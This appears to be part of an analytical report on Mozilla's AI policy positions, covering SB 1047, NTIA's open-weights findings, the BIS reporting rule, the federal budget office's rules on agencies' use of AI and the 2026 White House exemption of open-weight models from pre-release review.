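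Mozilla also thanked NTIA because it had "heard these concerns". NTIA said it based its findings largely on public feedback, and it adopted the marginal-risk approach that the letter had recommended. However, many others had commented too, and the approach came from researchers whose work NTIA could have read directly. NTIA agreed with Mozilla, but we can't tell whether Mozilla influenced its decision.

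### California's SB 1047

The same summer, Mozilla had to take a position on a proposed binding law, California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill to prevent catastrophic harms such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024), the bill set testing and safety standards for developers of "covered models", which it defined by computing power. Developers who published a model's weights were not exempt.

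Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, sent Wiener a letter on 8 August. They praised his plan for CalCompute, a public computing resource, and called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation". But Mozilla (2024) and its partners thought the bill needed changes to its "fundamental structure". They objected to requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

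The comparison shows why the duty would be hard on open developers, who cannot see or control what people do with a downloaded model. But it assumes that a powerful AI model is about as dangerous as a word processor, which is what the two sides disagreed about. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer's inability to control it after release would be a good reason to test it first.

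The three organisations also asked Wiener to broaden the bill's definition of open-source AI, since developers often publish models with legal or technical limits on their use. A year earlier, in *Openness and AI*, Mozilla had told the EU to reserve special treatment for licences meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out limits on use. Mozilla was now asking for a looser definition, in a bill where it expected open developers to need more protection. It may have been compromising with its partners, or it may have learned how few developers met its standard.

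Wiener replied that the bill would not hurt open source or small companies. In an open letter that Mozilla and its partners quoted, he called open sourcing "a critical driver of innovation and security". The final bill initially covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them. Supporters also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for serious dangers, so the bill would only hold them to that promise.

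This addresses the fear that a start-up would have to comply, but not the fear that a large company would stop publishing models that start-ups use. The importance of the second fear depends on how many developers would stop publishing and how dangerous their models would have been, which neither side could know in 2024.

After the legislature passed the bill at the end of August, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but warned that the bill would make AI less safe. It singled out only one provision, which gave a new board oversight of the computing thresholds but didn't require the board to update them "as AI proves safe". Mozilla asked Governor Gavin Newsom to "pursue alternatives", which effectively meant a veto, though it didn't use that word.

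Newsom vetoed the bill, and campaigners celebrated in pieces such as *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Nothing in his veto message suggests that Mozilla persuaded him. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Mozilla, by contrast, feared that the bill's thresholds would eventually cover too many models.

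Mozilla's opposition to this one bill doesn't show that it opposed all binding rules for open models, since a supporter of regulation can think a particular bill badly drafted. But Surman had told the Senate that open-source developers should meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", and the bill was a serious attempt to write such criteria into law. Mozilla explained what was wrong with the bill's criteria without proposing its own, so we still don't know which safety requirements it would have accepted for a powerful open model.

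Mozilla responded more constructively to another California law, the AI Transparency Act, where the conflict was narrower. As drafted, the law's provisions on revoking licences conflicted with open-source licences, which are meant to be irrevocable. GitHub, the code-hosting company, said it joined Mozilla Corporation, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments that would fix this while keeping the law's purpose.

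### The reporting rule

Mozilla was also more accommodating when the federal government asked only for information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule to carry out the order's reporting duty, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies above the order's computing thresholds would have to report to the bureau every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then send follow-up questions.

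In its comments of 11 October, Mozilla (2024) did not oppose the rule but asked the bureau to explain how the duty would apply to open-source projects, to review the thresholds at least every six months, and to say when a project counts as "planned". It gave the example of an American who contributes in their spare time to a large open project that later crosses the threshold. This person might not know who started the project or where it was going, let alone control it.

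The example identified a real gap in the draft, but the case was unlikely in practice because such a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Mozilla's request for regular reviews was more important. It was meant to keep the rule focused on the most advanced models as computing got cheaper. However, models also get better at a given size. NTIA had pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests. A threshold that only rises could therefore miss smaller models that had become just as capable.

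Mozilla also suggested that the bureau add questions for companies about training data and the results of red-teaming for bias, security flaws and other concrete harms. Narayanan and colleagues had criticised the order for requiring so little such transparency. Mozilla's request would have partly addressed that criticism, although companies would have reported to the government and not necessarily to the public.

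Mozilla accepted a binding reporting duty that could apply to open models, and in some respects wanted to extend it. The duty differed from SB 1047 because telling the government about a model does not stop anyone from publishing it. Three months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out.

### Testing the government's own AI

On rights, the most important result of Biden's order for Mozilla was a set of rules that the White House budget office issued in March 2024. They applied to AI that federal agencies build or buy for their own use, and Mozilla said it was "thrilled" with them.

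Mozilla approved of how the rules for agencies' use of AI separated harmless uses from risky ones. An agency could digitise paper documents without extra checks, but it needed them to use AI to decide who gets asylum. AI that controlled an electrical grid needed an impact assessment, testing in real conditions, independent evaluation and a way for humans to override it. For AI that screened job or loan applications, the agency also had to reduce bias and give people a reasonable way to opt out. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not comply.

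The rules also gave Mozilla some of what Surman had asked for on purchasing. Agencies were to share their own AI code, models and data, and to avoid depending on one supplier. But the rules did not direct them to prefer open source when buying AI, and Mozilla asked the government to make open-source requirements more explicit in its later work on procurement.

When Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the budget office's rules remained in force because they were in a separate document. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and gave the budget office 60 days to revise its rules.

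Mozilla responded by campaigning publicly with veterans' and consumer groups. Its *Open Letter to the White House* asked Trump to keep the requirements to test AI and report on it before agencies use it in areas such as healthcare, benefits and security. The letter called these "basic best practices in engineering and risk management" and warned that errors would hurt older people, veterans and consumers. The campaign page described Trump's order as one "to eliminate critical AI protections". The letter more accurately said that the order "threatens to strip away" safeguards, since the budget office had not yet decided what to change.

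In April 2025 the budget office replaced the rules with a memorandum that still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. This requirement was close to the letter's main request, but there is no evidence that the letter caused it.

Mozilla defended rights consistently under both presidents. The choice was also easy, because these rules bind the agency that uses a system and leave developers free to publish whatever they like. Mozilla could support protecting people from a badly tested benefits system without accepting any limit on open weights.

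### Openness under Trump

In March 2025, between the revocation and the new memorandum, Mozilla responded to a White House request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. Mozilla again asked for public computing power for researchers and more use of open models by governments. It opposed export controls on open-source AI and urged policymakers to "resist governance approaches that restrict AI models overall", preferring more targeted responses to harm. It also asked for training programmes and data on AI's energy use.

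Mozilla had changed its tone to suit the new administration, and now stressed that open models would lead people around the world to build on American technology. It still called for accountability, but its summary had no separate recommendation on privacy or discrimination, which had been central to its response to Biden. Trump's plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models. Mozilla had wanted this, but so had much of the technology industry.

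The industry made its own case for open-weight models on 24 July 2026 in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Mozilla was among the first 25 signatories, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, which had organised the investors' letter to Biden. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers.

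In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), explained why Mozilla had signed. He argued that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people we should fear "were never customers". Many of the strongest open models also come from companies outside the US government's reach.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a criminal who wants to use a closed model must become a customer or steal it. Developers keep the weights private to create that barrier. Krikorian's better point is that the criminal can download an open model instead, which holds unless the closed model is well ahead of every open one.

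How far open models lag behind closed ones therefore matters. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* estimated the lag at about 4.4 months. Such a short lag helps anyone who wants to compete with the leading companies, but under NTIA's plan it would leave the government only a few months to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, gather evidence and agree on a response before open models caught up.

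Mozilla also tried to define openness. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (20 August 2026), Surman presented a framework that he and others had developed after a 2024 meeting with Columbia University. The framework describes degrees of openness separately for a system's data, code, weights and documentation. It bases safety assessments on the whole system around a model, including its safeguards and moderation, and does not recommend a single level of openness.

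This describes the technology better than a division into open and closed. Mozilla's September report examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But a legislator who wants to exempt open models still needs a cutoff, which the framework deliberately omits. Its view of safety also fits closed products better than open models, because someone who downloads the weights can build a completely different system around them, without the original safeguards.

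In June 2026, Trump signed an order on the risks of advanced AI. CBS News reported in August that the administration would ask companies to share powerful models with the government before release, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified that the exemption was for models made by American companies.

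The exemption came less than two weeks after the industry letter, but no source links the two, and Mozilla was one signatory among many much larger companies. The exemption also mattered less than it might seem, because the testing was voluntary. It differed from what Mozilla had asked for in the past. Surman had accepted oversight for open-source developers in 2023, and Mozilla had asked for clearer reporting rules in 2024, not an exemption from them. The White House had still not published the terms on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

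The exemption may also be temporary. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities improved sharply. If the government reviewed a model only after its release, it could still learn how dangerous the model was, but it could no longer keep the weights from spreading.
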